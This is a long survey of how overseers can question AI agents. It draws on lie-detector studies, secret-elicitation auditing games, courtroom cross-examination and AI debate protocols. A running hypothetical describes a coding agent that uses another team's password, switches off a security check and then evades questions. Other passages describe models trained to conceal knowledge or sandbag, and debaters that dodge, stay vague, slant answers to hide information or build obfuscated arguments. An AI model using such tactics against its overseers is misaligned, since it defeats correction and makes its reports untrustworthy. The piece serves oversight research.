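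The overseer learns little about the security check this way, since the log already records it, but the agent's answer suggests how far to trust its account of the other 180 entries. If the agent volunteers the change and gives a plausible reason, the overseer has a little more cause to trust the rest of its account. If the agent hides the change, the overseer has good reason to do a full review. However, an agent might also omit the change because a summary left it out, so the overseer should first find out whether the agent still had the information.

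A capable agent might also work out from the questions which entries the overseer has seen, especially if the overseer asks three questions in a row about security settings. Asking equally specific questions about ordinary parts of the work would help hide what the overseer is looking into, but it would take everyone more time.

### Unrelated questions as a lie detector

Masip and colleagues point out that when researchers asked people the same "unexpected" questions in several interviews, the questions were unexpected only in the first one. An overseer can avoid this with a language model by restoring the conversation to the point before any questions were asked, so that every question is the first one the model receives.

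Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this ability to build a lie detector that does not require the true answer. They got models to give false answers to questions they normally answered correctly. After each answer, they asked the same 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation between questions. Twenty-four of the questions concerned lying, ten asked about facts such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 were ambiguous or meaningless. A simple statistical classifier then used the pattern of yes and no answers to estimate the probability that the model had just lied.

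GPT-3.5, the main model in the experiments, never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked whether it had just told one. The unrelated questions worked surprisingly well. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-3.5 was instructed to lie, the AUC was close to 1, even on topics absent from the detector's training data. It was at least 0.94 for four versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to lie.

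The detector did less well on lies that more closely resemble an agent's evasions. Its AUC was 0.76 when GPT-3.5 played roles with a motive to lie, such as a salesperson with a faulty product. When GPT-3.5 agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, though using the exact probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised it to 0.74. Pacchiardi and colleagues could not explain why the method worked. They also found that it partly detected a readiness to lie in future, so it could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so.

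These were early models, and later tests have been less favourable. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors. One was based on the unrelated-question method. Two measured activity inside the model, one of them after asking the model whether it had lied. The fourth was a second AI model that read the first one's private reasoning. When models from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters lied under instructions, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. This is welcome, since more capable models might be expected to hide their lies better.

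Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to conceal something without being told to. One set believed that the user was female, and another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions written in English. These models stated the truth in their private reasoning and denied it in their replies. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing would score 50%. The two older detectors scored 52% and 50%, and the detector that used a follow-up question about lying scored 65%. The model that read the private reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

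Many of the lies were claims of ignorance. When a model was asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information, even though it had written in its reasoning that it knew. Lie detectors would probably do even worse if the model truthfully answered a different question from the one it was asked.

Even a detector that is right 82% of the time would flag many honest answers as lies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are lies and the detector is equally accurate on lies and honest answers. It would flag 41 lies and 171 honest answers, so about four in five flagged answers would be honest. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

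### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Some researchers try to get the hidden information itself rather than determine whether the model has lied. They test their methods in auditing games, where one team trains a model to conceal something and an investigator tries to discover it. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. One gave hints about a secret word it would not say, one followed a coded instruction it would not reveal, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

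Direct questions got little information, because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models to resist them. Showing a model many examples of assistants revealing their secrets did not help either. The best methods changed the form of the conversation. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, announcing that a secret followed, and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. The methods worked much less well on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, although asking for it in another language helped.

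These methods work by taking away the model's choice about whether to answer. An overseer who can only chat with an agent cannot use them, because they require control over text that the agent would normally write. They might also lead an agent with nothing to hide to invent a secret, because its own reply appears to promise a confession. The success rates do not measure this risk, since every model in the game had a secret.

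Ordinary questions can also expose a secret. Cooney and colleagues asked one of the models that denied knowing the user's gender to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is male or female. The model used the feminine forms. An overseer could likewise expose the model that did badly at mathematics in English by asking the same questions in French, since it performed normally in every other language. As with the restaurant drawing, the model has learned to hide something when asked one way, and the overseer asks in another.

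### How much the overseer has to know first

Asking for a French translation is clever only if the overseer already suspects that the secret concerns gender. The auditor in the study by Cywiński and colleagues had a similar advantage. Before guessing, it knew whether the secret was a word, a coded instruction that the model followed or the user's gender. For gender, it had only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time. For the coding agent, this would be like telling the overseer that the agent had misused a password and asking which one.

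Every kind of deliberate question requires some knowledge of this kind. To surprise the agent, the overseer has to know what the agent expects and have a record or a second account to compare with the answer. The overseer also needs to have evidence before withholding it. Unrelated questions require the least knowledge of what happened, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that setting the threshold for an accusation can require examples already labelled as lies or truths. The right threshold also varied between some of their experiments.

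The log is the obvious place to start, for instance with the 40 entries that a simple search of the coding agent's log finds. Specific questions may also help while an agent is still working. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Monitoring*, found that questions based on an agent's observed behaviour reduced how often agents completed unwanted side tasks, while generic questions did not.

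An overseer who asks only about suspected problems will miss the ones nobody thought of. In the tests of Mythos 5, for example, one poorly chosen question would have missed half the cases. The chance that an overseer will think of the right question can't be calculated, unlike the chance that a random draw will hit a bad entry.

### Letting a model write the questions

An overseer with thousands of transcripts will want an AI model to think of the questions. Cywiński and colleagues supplied the methods and most of the questions themselves, and the auditor model mainly interpreted the results, so they did not test this directly. They suggest that future auditing agents could form their own hypotheses, choose tools and combine the findings with little human help.

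A model that writes the questions but has too little knowledge may cover only the parts it half understands, as the weaker model in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues may have done on hard questions. It may also share the agent's blind spots, as METR's analysis agents often did when they adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. If the question-writer and the agent are the same model, the agent might predict the questions by considering what it would ask.

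The overseer can test a question-writer on cases where the answer is known, for instance by mixing logs that contain planted bad actions with logs from honest agents. The honest logs are essential because, without them, a question-writer that treats every agent as guilty would score very well.

Cooney and colleagues point out that to show a model is lying, people who build tests of concealment must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test builders can therefore use only models whose lies are detectable in at least some setting. In the researchers' own experiments, that setting was the model's private reasoning. They were unsure that many models in earlier tests believed what they were supposed to be hiding. A question-writer that passes every available test might still fail against an agent that conceals things in a way no one has learned to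 verify.

Letting a model add questions to a random check, as in the mixed protocol of Zhang and colleagues, is safer than letting it replace the check. If the model's questions are poor, they waste the overseer's time and lengthen an honest agent's review, but they don't make a guilty agent more likely to pass.

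## When an opposing lawyer picks the questions

In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, lawyers who want to discredit the witness do much of the questioning in court. The lawyer who called the witness asks questions first, in direct examination, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines the witness. The opposing lawyer usually knows the case better than the jury and has a strong reason to notice when an answer avoids the question. If an adversarial model questioned the coding agent, the overseer would be in the jury's position.

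The drawback is that the opposing lawyer wants to win. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) explains that cross-examination is meant to get the witness to agree with facts that help the lawyer's case, and to discredit unfavourable evidence or the witness who gave it. Neither aim requires the lawyer to find out what happened. One legal textbook calls open-ended questions "disastrous" in cross-examination because they let the witness add information that could harm the lawyer's case. An opposing questioner may therefore avoid asking an agent anything that would clear it.

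### How lawyers pin down an evasive witness

A leading question suggests its own answer. Under Rule 611 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*), courts should ordinarily allow leading questions in cross-examination, but in direct examination only where necessary to develop the testimony. If a questioner asks the coding agent how it got into the customer database, the agent can talk at length about its authorised access. If the questioner says, "You logged in with another team's password, didn't you?", the agent has to admit it, lie or visibly avoid the question.

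The law allows leading questions on cross-examination because it assumes that a witness is less open to suggestion from the other side's lawyer, according to *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*. The word "ordinarily" in the rule allows for cases where this assumption fails. For example, if a patient sues a doctor and calls the doctor as a witness, the doctor's own lawyer does the cross-examination and should not ask leading questions. The same objection to leading questions applies when an AI agent tends to agree with whoever questions it.

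Trial lawyers also learn to put only one fact in each question. If the overseer asks, "Did you take another team's password and use it to steal customer records?", the agent can say no on the grounds that it copied the records and did not steal them. A lawyer would break the question up:

- You opened a password file during this job?
- The file belonged to another team?
- Nobody told you to open it?
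- You used a password from it to log in to the customer database?
- You copied a table of customer records?

The overseer can check each answer against the log or the agent's instructions. The agent will also find it harder to pretend to misunderstand or to bury the answer in detail. However, the questioner must already know or suspect every fact on the list, as with other deliberate questions.

If a witness answers a different question from the one asked, the lawyer can ask the judge to strike the answer, so that the jury must disregard it. In California, any party can have an unresponsive answer struck, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2026). Under such a rule, the coding agent would gain nothing by replying that it used the test database password as instructed. But the lawyer would still have to ask again to get the missing answer. An overseer could improve on this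 procedure by using software to remove irrelevant replies before reading them, whereas jurors have already heard an answer by the time it is struck.

Lawyers can also confront a witness with an earlier statement. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024) describes a federal rule change that normally gives the witness a chance to explain or deny the statement before the lawyer introduces outside proof of it. This is fair to honest witnesses, who may have a good explanation, and it also makes dishonest witnesses commit to a story.

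Federal courts used to treat most of a witness's earlier contradictory statements only as a reason to doubt the witness. A statement counted as evidence of what happened only if it came from a formal proceeding where lying would have been perjury. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removes this requirement from 1 December 2026. The committee that drafted the amendment reasoned that the witness is in court, where lawyers can ask about the earlier statement and jurors can watch the witness deny it or try to explain it away. An AI agent's earlier statements include the notes it wrote while working. If the coding agent noted that a security check was blocking its change, and later claims that nothing blocked it, the note is evidence of what happened as well as a reason to distrust the agent.

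Rule 611's limit on cross-examination would be a bad model for overseers because it gives the side that calls a witness some control over the topics. Questions should stay within the subjects of the direct examination and matters affecting the witness's credibility, unless the court allows more. If the coding agent had spoken only about the payment test, a questioner under this rule might have needed permission to ask about the code it uploaded.

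### The Swiss bank account

*Bronston v. United States* is about what happens when a lawyer fails to follow up. Samuel Bronston owned a film company. In 1962 the company had 37 bank accounts in five countries, and it later sought an arrangement with its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath to find out what assets the company had. According to Chief Justice Warren Burger's 1973 opinion, the lawyer asked, "Do you have any bank accounts in Swiss banks, Mr. Bronston?" Bronston answered, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?", and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer moved on to ask whether anyone else had held Swiss accounts for him.

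Everything Bronston said was true. He had no Swiss account at the time of the hearing, and his company had once held one in Zurich. But he had previously held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn cheques on it totalling more than $180,000.

The lawyer could easily have missed this. Burger notes that competent witnesses do not usually give irrelevant answers, so a listener will look for some logic in the reply. The obvious explanation for Bronston's mention of the company was that he had never had a Swiss account himself.

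A jury convicted Bronston of perjury. An appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a half-truth can be a lie by implication if the witness deliberately gives it in place of a proper answer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the perjury law applies to a witness who *states* something they do not believe, and Bronston had at most implied it.

Burger also argued against extending the law to cover true but misleading answers. Honest witnesses often give unresponsive answers under pressure, because they misunderstand a question or read too much or too little into it. If jurors had to guess whether a true answer was meant to mislead, witnesses could be prosecuted because a lawyer asked bad questions, and that fear might discourage people from testifying. The lawyer could have solved the problem by following up with "Did you personally ever have a Swiss account?" Bronston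 would then have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer.

The court therefore put the burden on the questioner, who must recognise an evasion and "bring the witness back to the mark". An overseer can give much of this work to software. Even a weak model could compare each reply with the question and ask again when something is missing, because noticing that an answer about the company does not address a question about Bronston requires no knowledge of Swiss banks.

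Some evasions are harder to notice. If the coding agent produces three log entries showing authorised logins but leaves out a fourth login, its answer looks complete. A careful lawyer would ask, "Are those all the logins?" The agent would then have to reveal the fourth or tell a plain lie that the overseer can check. An honest agent can easily answer such questions, though one that has lost part of its record should be free to say so.

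In a footnote, Burger quotes a legal commentary that links responsibility for a misleading omission to control over the questions. The law is fairly strict with fraudsters who use true statements to create a false impression, because they usually choose and arrange the statements themselves. A courtroom witness bears less of the blame because the lawyers and the judge largely control how much the witness says. By this reasoning, an agent that leaves the stolen password out of a report it wrote itself deserves less leniency than an agent that was answering questions and was never asked about the password.

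The law does not apply this distinction everywhere. *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* (Howe) describes the case of Patrick Daley Thompson, who borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When a loan servicer and government contractors tried to recover the money, Thompson told them he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the law he was charged under covers false statements, not true statements that mislead. It left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's statements were false.

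Claiming to have forgotten is riskier for a witness. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1753. Perjury Cases*, a false claim to have forgotten can be perjury if prosecutors show that the witness once knew the fact and still remembered it when testifying. They can do this by pointing to other events from the same time that the witness does remember. An overseer can question an agent in the same way. If the coding agent can describe in detail what it did just before and after the login but says it has no record of the login, the overseer has some reason to be suspicious, unless a summary dropped that step.

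### Whether cross-examination finds the truth

Many lawyers believe that cross-examination is vital for finding the truth and poses no problem for a truthful witness. Psychologists have tested this mainly with children, because of concern about how courts treat child witnesses. Zajac and colleagues describe a study of transcripts from real trials in which children aged 5 to 13 gave evidence about sexual abuse. Under cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least part of their testimony, and some withdrew their allegations. It is impossible to tell from the transcripts which version was true.

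In a 2003 experiment, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer let each child describe the visit freely and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the child watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. If a child had said they tried on handcuffs, the interviewer might ask whether the handcuffs were heavy and then suggest that someone had told the child to say that.

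Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. Their accuracy after cross-examination was no better than chance, even among the many children whose first answers had all been correct. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake, so a changed answer didn't show which version was true.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better in a repeat of the experiment. They changed fewer answers, and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still abandoned 43% of their correct answers. If witnesses like these got 90 of 100 answers right, they would abandon about 39 of the right ones. Even if cross-examination corrected all ten mistakes, only about 61 answers would then be right. At that rate, cross-examination could improve accuracy only if fewer than about 70% of the first answers were right. It is therefore a much better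 tool for questioning a probable liar than for routinely checking agents that are mostly honest.

Later experiments ruled out some other explanations. Children can become less accurate because someone interviews them twice, so O'Neill and Zajac (2012) asked one group the original questions again without any cross-examination. That group also became less accurate, but the drop was several times larger for the children who were cross-examined. In another experiment, children did equally badly whether the cross-examination came one to three days or eight months after the first interview, so fading memory was not the main cause either.

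Adults may have similar problems, although the evidence is thin. In 1988, Turtle and Wells showed a film of a simulated child abduction to adults and to children aged 8 and 12. The next day, they asked each person ten direct questions and ten cross-examination questions. All three age groups were less accurate on the cross-examination questions. The researchers did not describe these questions in detail, so it is hard to say how closely they resembled those asked in a real trial.

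Confusing questions can also lead honest witnesses to give wrong answers. Perry and colleagues asked children and teenagers about a short video, using either simple questions or "lawyerese", which included double negatives and several questions in one. More than 90% could tell whether they had understood the simple questions. When they thought they had understood the lawyerese, only 54% were correct. A witness who doesn't notice the confusion won't ask for clarification, and a wrong answer may look like a lie.

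### What the defenders say

Supporters of cross-examination can point out that these experiments mostly involved witnesses with no reason to lie. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, researchers coached some children to report wrongdoing they had not seen and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in the first interview. In the second, more of them told the truth under cross-examination than when the interviewer repeated the direct questions. However, cross-examination also led uncoached children to take back true allegations and made children less accurate about neutral events. It put pressure on both liars and honest witnesses, unlike the strategic interviews in Hartwig's research, where innocent suspects' statements still fitted the evidence.

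Another reply is that real lawyers do not follow a script. They listen to the answers and choose what to attack, whereas Zajac and Hayne's interviewers attacked everything. Crossman and colleagues asked experienced trial lawyers to cross-examine 12 children, many of whom had come to believe false things about an event after repeated suggestive interviews. Many of the children with false beliefs gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant, and an experiment with only 12 children could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the scripts were fairly realistic. *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children* cites studies of court transcripts from five countries in which lawyers relied heavily on leading, repeated and complex questions.

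The damage may also be temporary. In one experiment that Zajac and colleagues review, a new interviewer asked children the original questions again a week after cross-examination. The interviewer had gone with them to the event. The children's accuracy returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they had given in to the pressure without losing the memory. A neutral questioner could recover correct answers that a court would miss if it heard only the cross-examination.

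Finally, defenders argue that cross-examination is meant to help the judge or jury reach the right decision, so it should not be judged only by the accuracy of each answer. The main alternative is an inquisitorial system, in which the judge investigates and asks most of the questions. The economist Hyun Song Shin compared the two systems in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, using a mathematical model where both sides report selectively to suit themselves. The adversarial system did better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two sides. One reason to expect this is that each side will bring out what the other omits. A well-informed side's failure to offer anything in its own favour is also informative, whereas a neutral investigator may find nothing only because they looked in the wrong place.

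Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system is always better. In their model, the opposing sides have better information, but the investigator is neutral. The adversarial court relies on the most favourable evidence each side can produce, while the investigator averages a sample of evidence.

Which method is better can depend on the evidence. Suppose there are 20 independent estimates of the harm someone caused. If the estimates are spread evenly over a fixed range centred on the truth, the midpoint between the highest and lowest has a typical error about half that of the average. If they follow a bell curve, where an occasional estimate can be far from the rest, the midpoint's typical error is about 70% larger than the average's. Relying on each side's best evidence is therefore risky when a single item can be badly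 misleading. An adversarial model that reads the coding agent's log will present the entry that looks worst, and the overseer needs some way to check whether it is as bad as it looks.

### Leading questions for AI agents

Language models can also give in to suggestion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. GPT-3.5 did so in the lie-detection experiments by Pacchiardi and colleagues. An honest agent might therefore confess to something it did not do, and a dishonest one might accept a friendly suggestion that its actions were authorised.

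AI models probably abandon correct answers for different reasons than children do. Child witnesses find court stressful, and may agree with a lawyer to get the questioning over with. Developers train many models on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. Measures that help children in court, such as testifying by video link, are therefore unlikely to help an AI agent. An overseer also can't assume that a model will abandon correct answers as often as a six-year-old does, and has to measure the rate for each model on questions where the overseer knows the truth.

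The effects of a leading question are also much easier to undo on a model, because the overseer can reset the conversation, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did between questions. Without a reset, the leading question stays in the conversation and may influence every later answer.

Resetting also allows a test that no court could run on a human witness. The overseer restores the agent twice to the same point and asks questions that lead in opposite directions:

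| "You used only the passwords you were given, didn't you?" | "You used another team's password, didn't you?" | What the overseer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent denies it whichever way the question leads |
| No | Yes | The agent admits it whichever way the question leads |
| Yes | Yes | The agent is following the suggestion, so neither answer is reliable |
| No | No | The answers conflict, and the agent may be confused or resisting both suggestions |

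The test mainly protects honest agents, by showing when an agent confessed only to agree with the questioner. It does not expose a determined liar, who will deny the theft both times. Models can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so the overseer should repeat each question several times before giving much weight to a difference.

An agent with a log is better protected than most child witnesses. In many abuse cases there is little to compare the child's account with, so a retraction can decide the outcome. When the coding agent admits to using another team's password, the overseer can ask which log entry records the login and look it up. If the log is complete and has no such entry, the admission was false.

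## When an adversarial model picks the questions

An adversarial model can question several copies of an AI agent separately and compare their answers, while a lawyer can question only one version of a witness, who has usually heard every earlier question. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this form of cross-examination after experiments in 2019 in which people defending wrong answers kept evading direct questions.

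The trials tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

### Debaters who avoided the question

Language models could not yet argue well enough to test the idea, so the OpenAI team, led by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, had people play the debaters. Two people who understood physics argued about puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judges were meant to be people who found the puzzles confusing, and the team wanted them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes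 on the debate.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too unclear to answer. One stalled by claiming not to know what a question meant, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Even very able judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

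The honest debaters knew the subject and could see that their questions had gone unanswered, but they still could not convince the judge. An overseer who lets an adversarial model question an agent in free conversation could easily have the same trouble.

The team then had each debater split its answer into smaller claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with just one disputed claim. This structure made it harder to change the subject, so dishonest debaters turned to ambiguous words. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air when defending one claim, and the ice alone when defending the next. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also had too little space to define every term.

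### Questions to a copy of the opponent

As a remedy, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues saved a copy of a debater whenever it made a claim. The opponent could later question that copy out of the judge's sight and quote its answers in the debate. The copy had no information about what had happened since the claim, and it could not communicate with other copies.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and that there are two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first claim, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Either defence sounds reasonable on its own, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

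The honest debater can ask copies what "between 5 and 10" means:

| What the copies answer | What the honest debater does next |
|---|---|
| More than 5, and at most 10 | Attacks the second claim, because 7 is the only prime in that range |
| From 5 to 10, including both ends | Accepts both claims but points out that the ranges overlap, so the totals cannot be added |
| Some give one meaning and some the other | Quotes the contradiction to the judge |

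A copy can't pick the more convenient meaning because it has no information about which claim the opponent will attack. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If five copies are each equally likely to give either meaning, at least two will contradict each other about 94% of the time.

The adversarial model can test the coding agent's statement that it "used the access available to me" in the same way. It restores a copy of the agent from the moment it wrote those words and asks the copy whether "available" includes passwords it found during the job. If the copy says yes, the statement is no longer evidence that the agent kept to its instructions. If the copy says no, the log entry for the database login proves the statement false. This works only if the overseer kept both the model and a record of the agent's state, which was impossible for most of the agents in METR's investigation.

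Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that questioning saved copies was one reason debate came to seem much more promising to her, because it enforces a consistent story. But the OpenAI team could not copy its human debaters. When a debater gave an unexpected answer, the two sides replayed the debate from the earlier point, which relied on some good faith. The team found the results encouraging, but the trials tested only an approximation of the method.

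### Staying vague

A debater might also avoid the trap by answering every question vaguely. If all its copies reply that the question is badly framed, the opponent has no contradiction to quote and no definition to attack.

The OpenAI team answered that a debater has to say something specific to win. If it won't say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote that reply as soon as the debater relies on the claim. Suppose the coding agent has to show that it stayed within its instructions, and to do so it must claim that it used only the passwords it was given. If the agent's copies will neither confirm nor deny this, the agent cannot use the claim, and its case is obviously incomplete.

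Cross-examination works only if the agent has to prove that it behaved well. If the overseer assumes good behavior until someone shows otherwise, the agent can give vague answers without penalty. The OpenAI researchers thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination even when the debater bears the burden of proof. That burden can also hurt an honest agent that has lost part of its record, unless the overseer lets it fill the gap from the log.

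Some slanting is too slight for an opponent to challenge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one side states a series of probabilities and a cross-examiner can dispute any that is wrong by more than a set amount. A debater can shift every number slightly, stay within the tolerance and still win. The shifts can carry information about some other matter, and the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes that the cross-examiner also check recent rounds together to catch persistent bias. An agent could similarly describe each of its 200 actions a little too favourably, without any single description being wrong enough to dispute.

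### How an opponent extends what the judge can check

Shamir's theorem, described earlier, shows that a verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by asking a single prover random questions. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can also settle any question in PSPACE, and the method is much easier to follow.

Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

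The debate can be short because Bob knows the true counts, so he finds Alice's mistake every time. If she had miscounted a single number and he picked halves at random, he would have roughly a one in a million chance of finding it.

Debate also works when the last small question needs human judgement, because the judge can answer it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that using the methods behind Shamir's theorem in such cases would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement.

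The method works only if the judge can read whatever the debaters are arguing about at each step. This is possible for a count of primes, but a claim about a long computation may involve a memory too large for the judge to ever read. A debater can describe such a memory only loosely, and can then change what the description means.

Cross-examination removes this limit. The opponent can ask a copy for any single digit of the huge object, and ask again later to see whether the answer has changed, so the debater has to behave as though it had written out the whole object before the debate began. This raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which is like NP except that the proofs can be exponentially long. The proof for a 100-character question might have more lines than any computer could store.

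Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. It also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater can predict what the copies will answer. Two copies of one model might not meet this condition, since one spends its effort on attack and the other on defence. The OpenAI researchers hoped to run both roles on a single model with shared internal activity, but they were unsure about the details.

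*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the focus on computing power, arguing that an AI system's advantage over people probably has more to do with facts it has learned. This fits the coding agent, whose main advantage over the overseer is that it knows what it did. An adversarial model can match that knowledge only by reading a reliable log. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

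### Unstable play, trick questions and collusion

Researchers hope that training two models against each other will lead to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. Cross-examination may prevent this. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent can't predict their answers. If the opponent is the same model, it can predict any answer that the copies can agree on without communicating. The OpenAI team thought that the resulting game had no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. Later debate protocols do have one. The problem matters less to an overseer questioning a finished agent, although the overseer still needs a good questioner.

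A more immediate danger is that a questioner could ask something so obscure that two copies of an honest agent give different answers. The OpenAI team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled, so one apparent contradiction could decide a debate. Yes-or-no questions make answers easier to compare, but copies could then agree by always saying yes. The overseer can prevent this by reversing the question's wording for some copies at random. To discourage obscure questions, the overseer can count only contradictions that affect the disputed claim and penalize the questioner for failed challenges.

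The questioner may also go easy on the agent. Barnes told Filan that a won debate is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. A questioner that is rewarded whenever the agent loses has a reason to raise them. But Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might pass up that reward during training, for instance by never using certain good counterarguments that it wants to hide from humans.

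One test they suggest is to keep the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the opponent had not been avoiding better strategies. They do not yet know how to guarantee this. An overseer can at least choose a questioner from a different developer and test it on logs with planted bad actions.

### Arguments too large to fault

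Even a determined and honest opponent may be unable to find the mistake in a long argument. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly verify that it is not prime, but finding its factors would take them too long. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but does not know which one to challenge.

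The OpenAI researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they described a general recipe. To defend a false claim, a debater picks a statement that neither side can settle, then argues that the statement is true and that it implies the false claim. Exactly one of these two steps is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The debater can defend each step in a similar way, by splitting it in two. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks a few will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

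Ruling against anyone who makes a long argument would be unfair, because honest arguments can be just as long. An honest expert may also know from experience with hundreds of similar cases that a claim is wrong, but find this hard to show a judge. The coding agent could exploit this by arguing that the security check it switched off was redundant, because 1,000 other parts of the company's code together prevent the same attacks. The adversarial model might have good reason to doubt this but be unable to name the faulty part.

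Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the mistake:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses one where it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn.
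4. In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new numbers are inconsistent with its earlier ones and the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error.
5. At the end, a human judges the last small claim, and the prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was.

The prover, rather than its opponent, therefore decides where to look next. This would normally help a dishonest prover, but here it gets more reward only by pointing to a real error in the estimates. Suppose one of ten claims is false, neither side can tell which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by just 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates that claim in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

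Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator with a manageable amount of extra computing can do well on average against a dishonest prover, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts. They corrected an earlier version of their main theorem, which had defined a key condition wrongly.

The honest prover depends on its argument being stable. An estimator could try to defeat a sound argument by assigning a small chance of error to every step. If all 100 steps of an argument must be right, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The smaller ρ is, the less the argument depends on any single step.

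Suppose a debater claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of the studies do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to switch sides, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In an argument that needs every one of its 100 steps, ρ is 100.

The protocol prevents a dishonest prover from gaining anything with an unstable argument, but it also makes an honest prover lose if they have no stable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. It still puts honest agents at a disadvantage, especially in work like mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof.

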